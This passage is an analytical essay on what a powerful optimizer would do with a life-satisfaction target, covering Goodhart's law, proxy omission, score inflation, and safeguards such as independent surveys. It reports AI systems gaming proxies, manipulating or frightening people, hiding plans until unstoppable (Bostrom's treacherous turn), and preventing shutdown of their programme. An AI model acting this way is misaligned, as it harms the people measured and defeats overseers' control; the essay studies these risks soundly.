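The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained found its own ways to win approval, but it could only write replies. A system that ran a health service or a national survey would have far more ways to raise the life satisfaction score, from treating Rosa's pain to dropping her from the sample. Researchers have disagreed since 2001 about what a very capable machine would do with a goal like this, though they first debated a goal based on smiles rather than survey answers.

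### From smiles to electrodes

Bill Hibbard thought that laws for robots would always be ambiguous, and feared that a machine would search them for loopholes. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), he proposed giving machines emotions instead. Engineers would first train a simple machine to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build what it had learned into a much more intelligent machine, so that human happiness would reward that machine and unhappiness would punish it.

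Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, objected in 2003 that a euphoric drug or quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy such a machine, which would seem to work until it had the power to replace people. Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered that any intelligent mind would learn that happiness goes with things like a loving family, freedom and friends, and would promote those. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice pleased him, but he had never considered drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

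Yudkowsky later imagined a galaxy filled with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this contradictory, because a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a human face.

Yudkowsky's response to Hibbard, *Magical Categories*, on Read the Sequences, makes two arguments. The first is that training examples may not settle how a machine should classify unfamiliar cases. A machine may distinguish a smiley face from a human face and still have to classify the smiley face as a smile or not. Training photographs that show only ordinary smiles, frowns, cats and cars are compatible with either answer. The second argument assumes that the machine classifies every smile exactly as Hibbard would. It can get smiles only by pleasing people while it is weak, but once it is strong enough, it can wire their faces into a permanent smile.

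A life-satisfaction score avoids much of the first problem because a recorded 9 is easy to recognise, though somebody still has to define who counts as a respondent. It doesn't avoid the second problem. A weak system might have to be useful to get a 9, but a strong one could get it in other ways.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known examples. A summary on the website of IEET, a technology think tank, says an AI told to make people smile might paralyse their facial muscles. If its programmers ruled that out, it might stimulate the part of the brain that controls those muscles. An AI told to make people happy might put electrodes in their pleasure centres. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his 2014 book, an AI is meant to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it answers questions helpfully, is charming and makes money,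 and the sponsor grows more pleased as the AI improves. Then it works out that electrodes would please the sponsor more reliably. It might hide this idea until nobody could stop it. Bostrom calls the sudden change in behaviour a treacherous turn.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) also stressed how hard it would be to define happiness in computer code. This is less of an obstacle now, because language models learn from text how people use the word. But understanding the word doesn't solve the problem, because Bostrom's AI already understands that nobody wanted electrodes. Its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant, so it cares what they meant only to avoid being switched off.

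There is some evidence that AI systems can recognise a bad action and take it anyway. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested AI agents in 40 scenarios where breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule would help them meet a performance target. When later asked to judge what they had done, the models often called it unethical. These were work tasks in a test environment, so they don't show that an AI would use electrodes, but they are a reason not to assume that a system will follow a rule because it understands it.

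### Four ways for a score to mislead

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a proxy can stop tracking a goal once someone optimises the proxy. The simplest, regressional Goodhart, requires only random error. If a charity tests 1,000 programmes and expands the ten with the largest measured rises in life satisfaction, some of those ten will have scored well partly by luck. If random error accounts for 40 per cent of the variation in results, and both the error and the true effects follow bell curves, then programmes that measured 2 points above average are really 1.2 points above it on average. The charity has still chosen good programmes, but they will raise life satisfaction less than the tests suggested.

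Extremal Goodhart happens when optimization pushes the score to values where the usual relationship no longer holds. Someone who answers 8 probably has a better life than someone who answers 6. But almost nobody answers 10 every year through illness and bereavement, so existing surveys provide little evidence about what such a life would be like. It could be wonderful, or the person could be so heavily drugged that nothing upsets them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as harder to anticipate than ordinary error, because the change can be sudden.

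In causal Goodhart, the optimizer intervenes in a way that breaks the link between the goal and the score. A person's life normally affects their judgment, which affects their answer. If a brain implant held their judgment at 9, the answer would no longer depend on their life, and if a clerk typed in a 9, it wouldn't depend on their judgment either. An intervention can also weaken the link while doing good. If poor sleep damages people's friendships and their satisfaction, helping everyone sleep would improve both, but satisfaction might then be a worse guide to who has friends.

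In adversarial Goodhart, another agent exploits the measure to serve different aims. A ministry might pay mayors a bonus for raising their towns' life satisfaction, and a mayor might respond by moving the unhappiest tenants to the next town. An AI system given the same target could act like the mayor. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studied how language models overoptimise an imperfect reward, warns that its models were too weak to manipulate the reward deliberately, and that its findings may not hold for models that can.

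How much harm the errors do depends partly on how common very large ones are. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the score as

score = goal + error

and work out what happens to the goal as someone selects for ever higher scores. If both terms follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising. In their second case, huge errors are far more common than huge improvements, and the largest errors tend to come with the worst outcomes. The goal then falls towards its minimum as the score rises.

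Fear resembles the second case, because frightened people exaggerate their satisfaction more and have worse lives. The mathematics doesn't carry over exactly, since it assumes that scores can rise without limit, but life satisfaction scores stop at 10. In practice, the outcome depends on whether most of the available ways to reach a very high score are good for people, and nobody has a list of those ways.

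### What the score leaves out

Even a score measured without error can fail if it omits something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, variety and the community's wellbeing, and they value the site at the sum of the four. Because attention and space are limited, the squares of the four amounts can total at most 100.

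The site's highest possible total is 20, with 5 of each. If its designers reward only revenue and engagement, the system ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, assuming neither can fall below zero. Revenue and engagement together rise from 10 to 14.1, but the total falls from 20 to 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that when a system settles on the best state it can reach for its objective, everything the objective omits is at its lowest possible level. If anything omitted were higher, the system could trade some of it for more of what it is rewarded for. The proof assumes that resources are limited and that the system can make any such trade.

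They also prove that people eventually end up as badly off as one cares to specify, under two further conditions. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad, and something omitted must be able to fall low enough. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that these conditions leave out realistic cases, because they require that there be no limit to how bad things can get. Neth also gives an example in which the starting point decides the result:

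value = happiness + beauty, where 2^happiness + 2^beauty can be at most 20

A system that maximises happiness alone ends with 4.25 units of it and no beauty. If the world began with 3 units of each, its total value falls from 6 to 4.25. If it began with 2 of each, its value rises from 4 to 4.25 despite the loss of all beauty. Neth therefore proposes a simpler condition for harm. Optimising a proxy eventually makes the world worse than it is now if the world has some of a good that the proxy omits, and losing all of that good would make the world worse no matter what else it gained.

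A life-satisfaction score omits facts that people don't know when they answer, such as the affair of Helen's husband, and it omits people whom nobody asks. These omissions are less obvious because people can weigh everything else they care about. Anyone who thinks no amount of satisfaction could make up for losing all contact with the truth should expect a strong enough optimizer to do harm. On the simplest life-satisfaction theory, Helen loses nothing, and the only losses are to people who aren't counted.

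### Paying for real and false gains

A simple model shows how an optimizer might divide its effort. Let w be the rise in the score that comes from better lives and b the rise that comes from inflation, by which I mean anything that raises answers without improving lives. The optimizer wants w + b to be as large as possible, but it has a limited budget B:

c_w × w²/2 + c_b × b²/2 = B

Here c_w and c_b set how expensive each kind of gain is, and the squares mean that each further bit of gain costs more than the last. The optimizer does best when the next bit would cost the same either way, so c_w × w = c_b × b, and

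b/w = c_w/c_b

If inflating the score takes a quarter of the resources needed for an equal real improvement, the optimizer produces four times as much inflation as improvement, and 80 per cent of the gain is false. With c_w = 1 and a budget of 0.1, the score rises by 1 point, of which only 0.2 is real. Spending the whole budget on better lives would have raised the score by only 0.45 points, all of it real.

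Inflation may be harmless, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes of exploits that raise an AI system's score but leave the quality of its work unchanged. Moving political questions to the end of a survey is an example. Frightening people is not. If each point of inflation lowers people's welfare by k points, then

change in welfare = w − k × b = w × (1 − 4k)

Welfare falls once k exceeds 1/4. At k = 0.5, the score rises by 1 point while welfare falls by 0.2 points. At the Treasury's 2021 value, an analyst would record a gain of £13,000 per person per year when people had lost the equivalent of £2,600. The loss grows with the square root of the budget, so an optimizer with four times the resources causes twice the loss.

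A bigger budget doesn't change the share of the gain that is false, but an ingenious optimizer can change it by finding easier ways to inflate the score. The table keeps the budget at 0.1 and k at 0.5, and changes only how much of the budget it takes to inflate the score by a given amount.

| Cost of inflation compared with real improvement | Rise in score | Share that is inflation | Change in welfare |
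|---|---|---|---|
| Four times as much | 0.50 | 20% | +0.35 |
| The same | 0.63 | 50% | +0.16 |
| Half as much | 0.77 | 67% | 0 |
| A quarter as much | 1.00 | 80% | −0.20 |
| A ninth as much | 1.41 | 90% | −0.49 |

The score improves in every row, while welfare gains shrink and then turn into losses. Someone who watched only the score would see a system getting steadily better at its job. This resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn, but it can happen without deception or a sudden change.

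The model's figures for the effort each route takes are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Some ways of inflating the score are also quickly exhausted, since a survey office can move its political questions only once. Still, the model suggests that an optimizer would first take whichever route is easiest for an institution in its position. For a survey office, that is probably changing the order of the questions. A government that can identify respondents might use fear. An AI assistant that talks to people every day could influence their expectations or memories, and a system that could easily alter brains might use none of these methods.

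### Leaving out the unhappy

Changing who is counted could be even easier. If eight people rate their lives 7 and two rate theirs 2, the average is 6. Excluding the two raises the average to 7. An optimizer that helped them instead would have to raise both ratings from 2 to 7 to get the same average.

A powerful optimizer could raise the average score by leaving hospitals and prisons out of the sample, or by encouraging unhappy people to emigrate. Hibbard warned in 2001 that a machine rewarded for average human happiness might do something worse and cause the deaths of unhappy people. He wanted machines to value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children.

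Adding up the scores instead of averaging them removes the incentive to eliminate unhappy people. The ten people's scores total 60, and removing the two unhappy people would lower the total to 56. But an optimizer could raise the total by creating more people, even people who would rate their lives 1.

Either method also rewards adding respondents who always answer 10. Adding ten of them to the original group would raise the average from 6 to 8 and the total from 60 to 160. They might be people bred or trained to be content, or computer programs that met a careless definition of a person. Tomasik (2014) points out that even distinguishing human beings from inanimate matter takes many common-sense principles, which somebody would have to program or teach. The tiny mannequins in Yudkowsky's 2003 objection are an extreme version of the same problem.

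### After everyone answers 10

If the target counts every future year, an optimizer would still have reason to act after everyone answered 10, the top of the scale, because keeping the answers there would raise its total score.

Suppose average life satisfaction has reached 9.5, and each year after the first there is a 1 per cent chance that a new government ends the programme and the average returns to 7 for good. Over a century, the optimizer should expect to lose about 37 years at the higher level, or 92 WELLBYs per person. Raising the average from 9.5 to 10 could add at most 50. The optimizer would therefore gain more by preventing anyone from ending the programme than by making people more satisfied.

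The last half point before 10 could be the most dangerous to pursue. People with good lives still lose friends and fall ill, and an ordinary life satisfaction score drops when they do. An optimizer could prevent some of those drops by curing diseases, but it could prevent the rest only by making people mind such events less. Fewer than a third of participants in Nilsson and colleagues' ladder experiment wanted to be at 10 anyway.

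Designers might set a lower target, such as an average of 8, and tell the system to stop there. Bostrom doubts that this would be enough. According to IEET's summary, a careful reasoner is never completely certain that it has reached its target, so it always has some reason to keep checking and adding to its work. The designers could ask for 95 per cent certainty instead, but the system might still reach it by a method they dislike. The warning is fair for machines that pursue one goal above everything else, but it is weaker for a system that also weighs the effort involved, because tiny gains in certainty would soon not justify more work.

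### When would improving lives win?

For a weak optimizer, improving lives may well be the cheapest way to raise the score. A $70,000 brain implant that raised life satisfaction by 2 points for five years would cost $7,000 per WELLBY, compared with the £165 listed for parkrun. AI agents can also behave well when they are only trying to do as well as they can. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), AI agents ran competing coffee roasters in a simulated market to maximise net income, and none of them traded with its rival or even sent it a message. They had no fixed target to meet and no threat of replacement, whereas pressure to meet targets is a common cause of accounting fraud in real firms.

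So this reply holds for a charity that can't alter the survey or punish respondents, though it would stop holding if false gains became easy enough to produce. It doesn't hold for a weak survey office, which could inflate its own figures with almost no effort.

Limited optimization may also be safe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that small improvements in a proxy help people if the proxy covers what they currently care about most and the system gives up other things only when that raises the proxy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a related conclusion about objectives that judge only outcomes in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective of this kind tends to cause a catastrophe, but the right limit on its capability produces something valuable. Random behaviour is harmless under the same conditions.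 For example, an incompetent system in charge of a power grid would struggle to get its changes accepted, so it would be unlikely to bring the grid down.

The right limit is hard to find. Neth suggests stopping when things start to get worse, but that works only if someone can tell, and harm may take years to appear. It also matters what the designers limit. In the cost model, removing the ways to inflate the score that use little of the budget turns the damage into a benefit, while shrinking the budget only reduces the damage. Some proxies may need no such limit, because, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, showing that a system can exploit a proxy doesn't show whether the result will be good or bad.

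The third reply is that a system need not pursue the literal score. IEET's summary mentions critics who think Bostrom assumes one particular kind of AI. A system trained to do what people intend could treat a life-satisfaction target as a good civil servant would. If told to raise the average to 8, it would try to find out what was making people unhappy, and it wouldn't consider deporting them. Hibbard's belief that an intelligent machine would understand happiness looks more plausible now than it did in 2003.

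This reply holds only if the designers have trained the system to follow their intentions. Tomasik argues that an AI that judges its plans by its present goals has no reason to fake its own reward, because faking it would stop the AI from achieving those goals. But if one of its goals is for people to answer 10, it could still achieve that goal by tampering with them. A system that understood its designers' intentions but had learned to pursue the score could predict which of its methods they would object to and hide those methods.

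## Can a wellbeing target be made hard to game?

A mayor who gets a bonus for raising residents' reported life satisfaction can do so by improving their lives or by one of the five other routes: changing the survey question, the standards or scale people use to answer it, what they can safely say, their mood or memories, or who takes part. An ideal fix would block all five routes, but each of these seven fixes blocks only some of them.

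| Repair | What it makes harder | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration questions | Teaching people to give higher numbers to everything | Changing how they rate their own lives; fear; mood; who is counted | Up to 18 extra questions per person |
| Experience sampling | Reordering questions; arranging a good final week | Drugs and brain stimulation; fear; who is counted | Many interruptions for each person |
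| Reports from friends and family | Coaching or cheering up only the respondent | Fear or low expectations that everyone shares; leaving out lonely people | A second interview and less privacy |
| Behaviour and health records | Changing answers without changing anything else | Manipulating the records; changing what people want | Less privacy |
| Delayed follow-up | Brief changes in mood; lies that people soon discover | Lasting changes to standards, brains or beliefs; unhappy people dropping out | Long waits and fewer answers |
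| Index of many aspects of life | Sacrificing one aspect to raise another | Anything that raises all the answers together | Long surveys, and more surveys to set the weights |
| Independent survey body | Rewording questions, deleting answers, choosing the sample | Anything that happens to people before the interview | Money and lasting political protection |

### Checking the answers

Calibration questions, such as how dark a circle is, miss any change that affects only how people rate their own lives. Asking people to rate descriptions of other people's lives instead works only if everyone pictures the same life and judges it as they would their own. *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) reports that formal tests have generally rejected these assumptions, although the correction may still improve the estimates. An optimizer could also exploit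 the correction. If analysts raise the life satisfaction scores of people who rate circles low, an app that taught its users to rate every circle a point less dark would add about a point to their corrected scores.

Experience sampling would stop an employer from raising scores by saving the best week for last. In a reply to readers of his newsletter, Fabian calls such measures more robust to problems of scale, but he doesn't think mood is the same as wellbeing. A target based on mood would also make drugs and brain stimulation more attractive, because they act on mood directly.

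*Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (Frey and Stutzer, 2008) describes Kahneman and Krueger's U-index, which avoids part of the scale problem. The index is the share of the day a person spends in episodes where their strongest feeling is a bad one. If a commuter rates her irritation 4 and her enjoyment 3, her journey counts as unpleasant, and it still does if she adds a point to every rating. But the index ignores how good the rest of the day is, so someone kept mildly content all day by a sedative would get a perfect score.

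Friends' and relatives' ratings of a person's life tend to agree with the person's own, so asking friends and relatives could expose an employer who had coached staff to rate their lives higher. This check wouldn't help where everybody fears the same officials or has the same low expectations, as Rosa's neighbours may. Some people also can't name a friend to ask, and if a survey office drops them, it loses some of the loneliest people and the average probably rises.

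Behaviour and health records don't depend on what people tell an interviewer. If reported satisfaction rises along with suicides and resignations, the reports may be unreliable. But institutions can manipulate records as well. Sickness absence falls when staff get healthier, but also when they are afraid to stay at home. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) points out that greater use of support services can mean either that conditions are worse or that help is easier to get.

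### Who runs the survey?

An independent survey office would stop the mayor from deleting low answers or inventing high ones. Frey (2012) warns in *Happiness And Public Policies* that outsiders could hardly detect either, and that a government could defend the deletions by claiming that very unhappy respondents hadn't taken the survey seriously. But he doubts that any public office can be fully independent. He argues that even formally independent central banks tend to give way to governments, and that academics who might expose manipulation also want research money and official posts.

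Even if the statistics office is honest, the average it reports depends on who answers the survey. Benjamin and colleagues list a response rate of 17 per cent for the ONS wellbeing questions in early 2023. Suppose half of a town would answer 8 and the other half 5. If 17 per cent of each half take part, the average is 6.5. If the unhappy half then become warier of interviewers and their response rate drops to 12 per cent, the average rises to about 6.8, although nobody's life has improved. The office can correct for this by giving more weight to respondents from underrepresented groups, but only if it knows which groups those are.

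Some precautions are easy to take. Benjamin and colleagues advise survey designers to randomise the order of questions, which would have revealed the effect of Gallup's political questions from the start. But no precaution of this kind protects people from intimidation before the interview, and even an independent interviewer would record a 9 from someone who gave that answer out of fear.

Frey prefers many competing happiness indices, published by groups such as trade unions and environmental organisations, so that no government controls the only figure people watch. This would make forgery easier to spot. But it would also give governments and pressure groups more indices to choose from, and Frey and Stutzer had already warned that both would pick the indicators that suit them or create new ones. To prevent that, a government would have to commit to its measures before seeing the results.

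### Many measures in one index

An index of many aspects of life needs weights, and Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2014), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, derive them from people's own preferences. They asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between pairs of options that differed in several aspects of wellbeing. If people would give up two points of one aspect to gain one point of another, the second gets twice the weight. A person's index is then

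index = (weight 1 × rating of aspect 1) + (weight 2 × rating of aspect 2) + …

Benjamin and colleagues report that, of the 136 aspects of wellbeing in the survey, people gave most weight to "freedom from corruption, injustice, and abuse of power in your nation". The top personal aspects were their own and their family's overall wellbeing, their family's happiness, and their own health.

This index would probably reveal that Rosa is in poor health, but not that Helen's husband is having an affair, because Helen would rate her marriage highly. It also gives uneven protection against changes in how people use the scale. Suppose the weights add up to 1 and life satisfaction has a weight of 0.1. Teaching people to rate only their life satisfaction a point higher raises the index by 0.1, but teaching them to rate everything a point higher raises it by a full point, as it would with a single question.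 Fear or a permanently elevated mood could also raise many ratings together.

The top personal aspects overlap, so an optimizer would concentrate on anything the index counted twice. It might also try to change the weights by persuading people to care most about whatever was easiest to supply.

Ruan and colleagues add measures that don't come from surveys. Their flourishing metrics cover physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing, and combine people's own ratings with figures such as debt, healthcare waiting times and air quality. Dividing the change in flourishing by the resources spent gives a project's "return on flourishing". A positive return isn't enough for approval, because the project should ordinarily meet five conditions:

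- It improves flourishing overall, compared with what would have happened without it.
- No important dimension falls below a threshold set in advance.
- No group that it substantially affects suffers an unacceptable loss.
- The result holds up under different weights, measures and time periods.
- No feasible alternative would do better.

In a hypothetical example, AI raises a company's output by 15 per cent and cuts errors by 12 per cent, but staff lose autonomy, financial security and contact with their teams. The company would have to redesign the project, no matter how profitable it was.

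Setting a minimum score for each part of wellbeing protects people better than weighting the parts does. Someone with 9 for life satisfaction and 1 for friendship has the same simple average, 5, as someone with 5 for both. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, which rates chatbots' replies, uses a geometric mean instead, which would give the first person √(9 × 1) = 3. If the minimum for friendship were 4, that person's result would fail. But minimum scores protect only the groups that somebody thinks to measure separately. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot learned to harm the 2 per cent of users who were susceptible, and a breakdown by age or sex might not have revealed them.

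A richer index therefore mostly increases the resources needed to game it, but that increase can still be worthwhile. In the cost model, people ended up worse off when inflating the score took a quarter of the resources needed for an equal real improvement. If extra measures made inflating the score take four times as many resources, people would gain overall, though half of the rise in the score would still be false. An optimizer could undo this benefit if it later found a way to inflate the score with fewer resources.

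Ruan and colleagues take two positions on whether to optimise flourishing directly. One of their formulas gives AI systems the objective

objective = a × (profit, engagement or output) + b × flourishing

with b approaching 1 as AI makes goods abundant. Yet they also say that return on flourishing should not operate as "an autonomous scalar objective", and that they have neither calibrated the weights nor tested the framework in a field trial. The more cautious position is easier to defend, since every part of the index is still a proxy.

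### Training a chatbot on what happens later

At ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Anderson and colleagues proposed an optional wellbeing mode for chatbots based on three principles. First, companies should reward later outcomes, such as less regret or steady progress towards a goal, as well as immediate approval. Second, users should be able to choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. Third, the chatbot should avoid paternalism by explaining why it disagrees and letting users overrule it.

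Companies would measure later outcomes by contacting willing users days or weeks after a conversation. Studies of the mode could use the Satisfaction With Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, a questionnaire about positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. Companies would first use the follow-ups to evaluate the mode, and would train on them only after validating them.

Waiting to survey users gives a passing mood time to fade, but it doesn't help with lasting false beliefs or changed standards. It can also hide real benefits, as when families stop noticing a better house. If unhappy users leave before the follow-up survey, the average rises, so a company would have to try to reach everyone who started using the product.

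Late feedback is also hard to learn from. If a user has 200 conversations and then answers one survey, the company can't tell from the answer which replies helped. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. It is worse for life satisfaction because a chatbot is only a small part of most people's lives, and Stutzer (2019), in *Happiness and Public Policy*, notes that detecting small effects on such broad measures takes very large samples. Suppose one version of a chatbot raises life satisfaction by 0.1 points more than another, and answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as in the Australian survey. A company would need about 3,500 answers for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If only 28 per cent of users replied, as in Anthropic's second survey, it would have to enrol about 12,600 users for each version.

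Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal, using the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest. The reply "They're probably just busy" is comforting each time, but weeks of such replies may delay an honest look at the situation.

The easiest method is to score each reply on features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping the user live with uncertainty. Researchers would have to check that these features lead to better outcomes, and a chatbot could learn to display them whether or not they helped. A harder method is to train a second model to predict how a conversation will turn out, and use its predictions as interim rewards. Designers can make these rewards cancel out over the whole conversation. The rewards then speed up learning without changing which behaviour earns the most, so they can't correct for a final measure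 that is wrong.

The most expensive signal compares whole conversations by what users say later, and favours those that led to less regret or greater clarity. It comes closest to measuring what matters, but it could still reward keeping people ignorant, because a user who never learns that the chatbot's advice ruined a good relationship won't regret following it.

Follow-ups could also become surveillance. Anderson and colleagues reply that companies should collect as little data as possible, and only from volunteers. They add that the alternative is to keep optimising engagement without auditing its long-term effects. They accept that defaults and labels can steer people even when the mode is optional. They give no results from a chatbot trained this way, so it is unclear whether the late signals would be strong enough to compete with users' immediate approval.

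### Should anyone maximise the score?

Frey and Stutzer oppose maximising national happiness even if researchers can measure it well. Politicians, they argue, have other goals. In their model, a government chooses policies to maximise

G = G(H, P, I), subject to V ≥ V′

where H is the population's happiness, P is politicians' private benefits, I is their ideological goals, V is votes, and V′ is the number of votes they need for re-election. A government that is sure of winning can pursue its own benefits and ideology. One that might lose will pursue votes, and the policies that win votes aren't always the ones that make people happy. Giving either government a formula for happiness doesn't give it a reason to follow the formula.

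Citizens would have reasons to misreport too. Frey imagines a left-wing voter who understates her happiness to punish a right-wing government, and a right-wing voter who overstates his to support it. If a country sent more money to unhappy regions, people there would have a reason to understate their satisfaction. Stutzer knows of no way to measure wellbeing that would give everyone an incentive to answer truthfully. These arguments about incentives don't show that people actually misreport. In a sample of 1,000, one person who understates their satisfaction by 3 points lowers the average by only 0.003, though an organised campaign could have a larger effect.

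Maximising the score also can't determine which decisions should depend on it. Frey and Stutzer ask whether a court should award less to an accident victim who adapts quickly, or whether materialists should pay less tax because losing money upsets them more. Stutzer adds the cases of drugs that induce happiness and machines that simulate it. Always choosing the option with the higher score would give an answer in each case, but someone has to decide on other grounds whether to accept it.

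Frey and Stutzer complain that maximisation reduces citizens to "metric stations", who report how they feel but decide nothing. Some evidence suggests that people value deciding. Stutzer describes an experiment by Olken in 49 Indonesian villages, which were randomly assigned to choose local development projects either through representatives or by a vote of all villagers. The two methods led to similar projects, but villagers who had voted directly were much more satisfied with the choice and more likely to consider it fair.

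Frey and Stutzer would instead use happiness research as evidence in democratic debate. Voters and ministers can use the finding that unemployment hurts people more than the lost income alone would, even if nobody is maximising a score. Stutzer hopes that people will keep answering honestly if the survey is one input among several and not a performance indicator. But evidence can easily become a target. Frey and Stutzer also favour regional and local happiness indicators to strengthen competition between politicians, which would give every mayor a reason to want a high score.

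### Income is gamed too

A government choosing between a flood barrier and a mental health clinic still needs some way to compare them. The economist Richard Layard, quoted by Frey and Stutzer, argues that principles such as freedom or kindness give little help with traffic problems or the treatment of criminals, so governments need an overarching objective. In *A happy choice*, Frijters, Clark and colleagues (2020) argue that this objective should be wellbeing, based on citizens' own evaluations of their lives. To judge a new regulation, they would "simply add up its effects on happiness" for the whole population.

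Economic figures can also be manipulated. Frey reports that Argentina's official inflation rate was 9.7 per cent when the real rate was about 24 per cent. Greece and Italy used accounting tricks to appear to meet the euro's budget deficit limit of 3 per cent of GDP. Some governments have lowered their unemployment figures by no longer counting the long-term unemployed.

Frey thinks national income is still harder to distort than reported satisfaction, because lying about satisfaction is free, whereas people who changed what they bought just to influence the income figures would waste their money. This explains why shoppers don't distort the figures, but it doesn't stop governments from doing so. A better reason to think income is harder to distort is that outsiders can check prices in shops. They can also run their own satisfaction survey, but if people are frightened or deceived, it may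 give the same wrong result as the official one.

The need for a common unit is a good reason to estimate how policies affect life satisfaction, but a weaker reason to reward anyone for raising it. A health service can use a trial to choose between two therapies without paying therapists according to their patients' scores. The trial still puts some pressure on the scores, because the developers of both therapies want to win, but much less than a system that adjusts its behaviour every day to raise them.

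### Limits on what the optimizer may do

Anyone who gives a powerful system this target can restrict its methods as well as improve the measure. A list of banned methods, such as threatening respondents or editing their diaries, is bound to miss some, so a list of permitted methods is safer. For example, the system might be allowed to arrange home repairs and medical appointments but need a person's approval for anything else. This would rule out some good ideas along with the bad ones, and approval would protect people only if the approver understood the plan.

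People who would refuse an experience machine beforehand might approve of it once inside, so the system would need their consent before it acted. The consent would also have to be specific. A woman who agrees to brain stimulation for depression hasn't agreed to a setting that makes her content with a violent marriage.

A right to leave or object would protect people whose complaints the score doesn't capture, but only if the system gained nothing by suppressing that right. If designers deducted points for every complaint, the system would have a reason to make complaining difficult. If they excluded people who had left from the average, it would have a reason to drive unhappy people away. An independent body would therefore have to handle complaints, and the survey would have to keep including people after they left. People who have never expected anything better might never complain, so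 the right to object would help them only if someone also told them what they could ask for.
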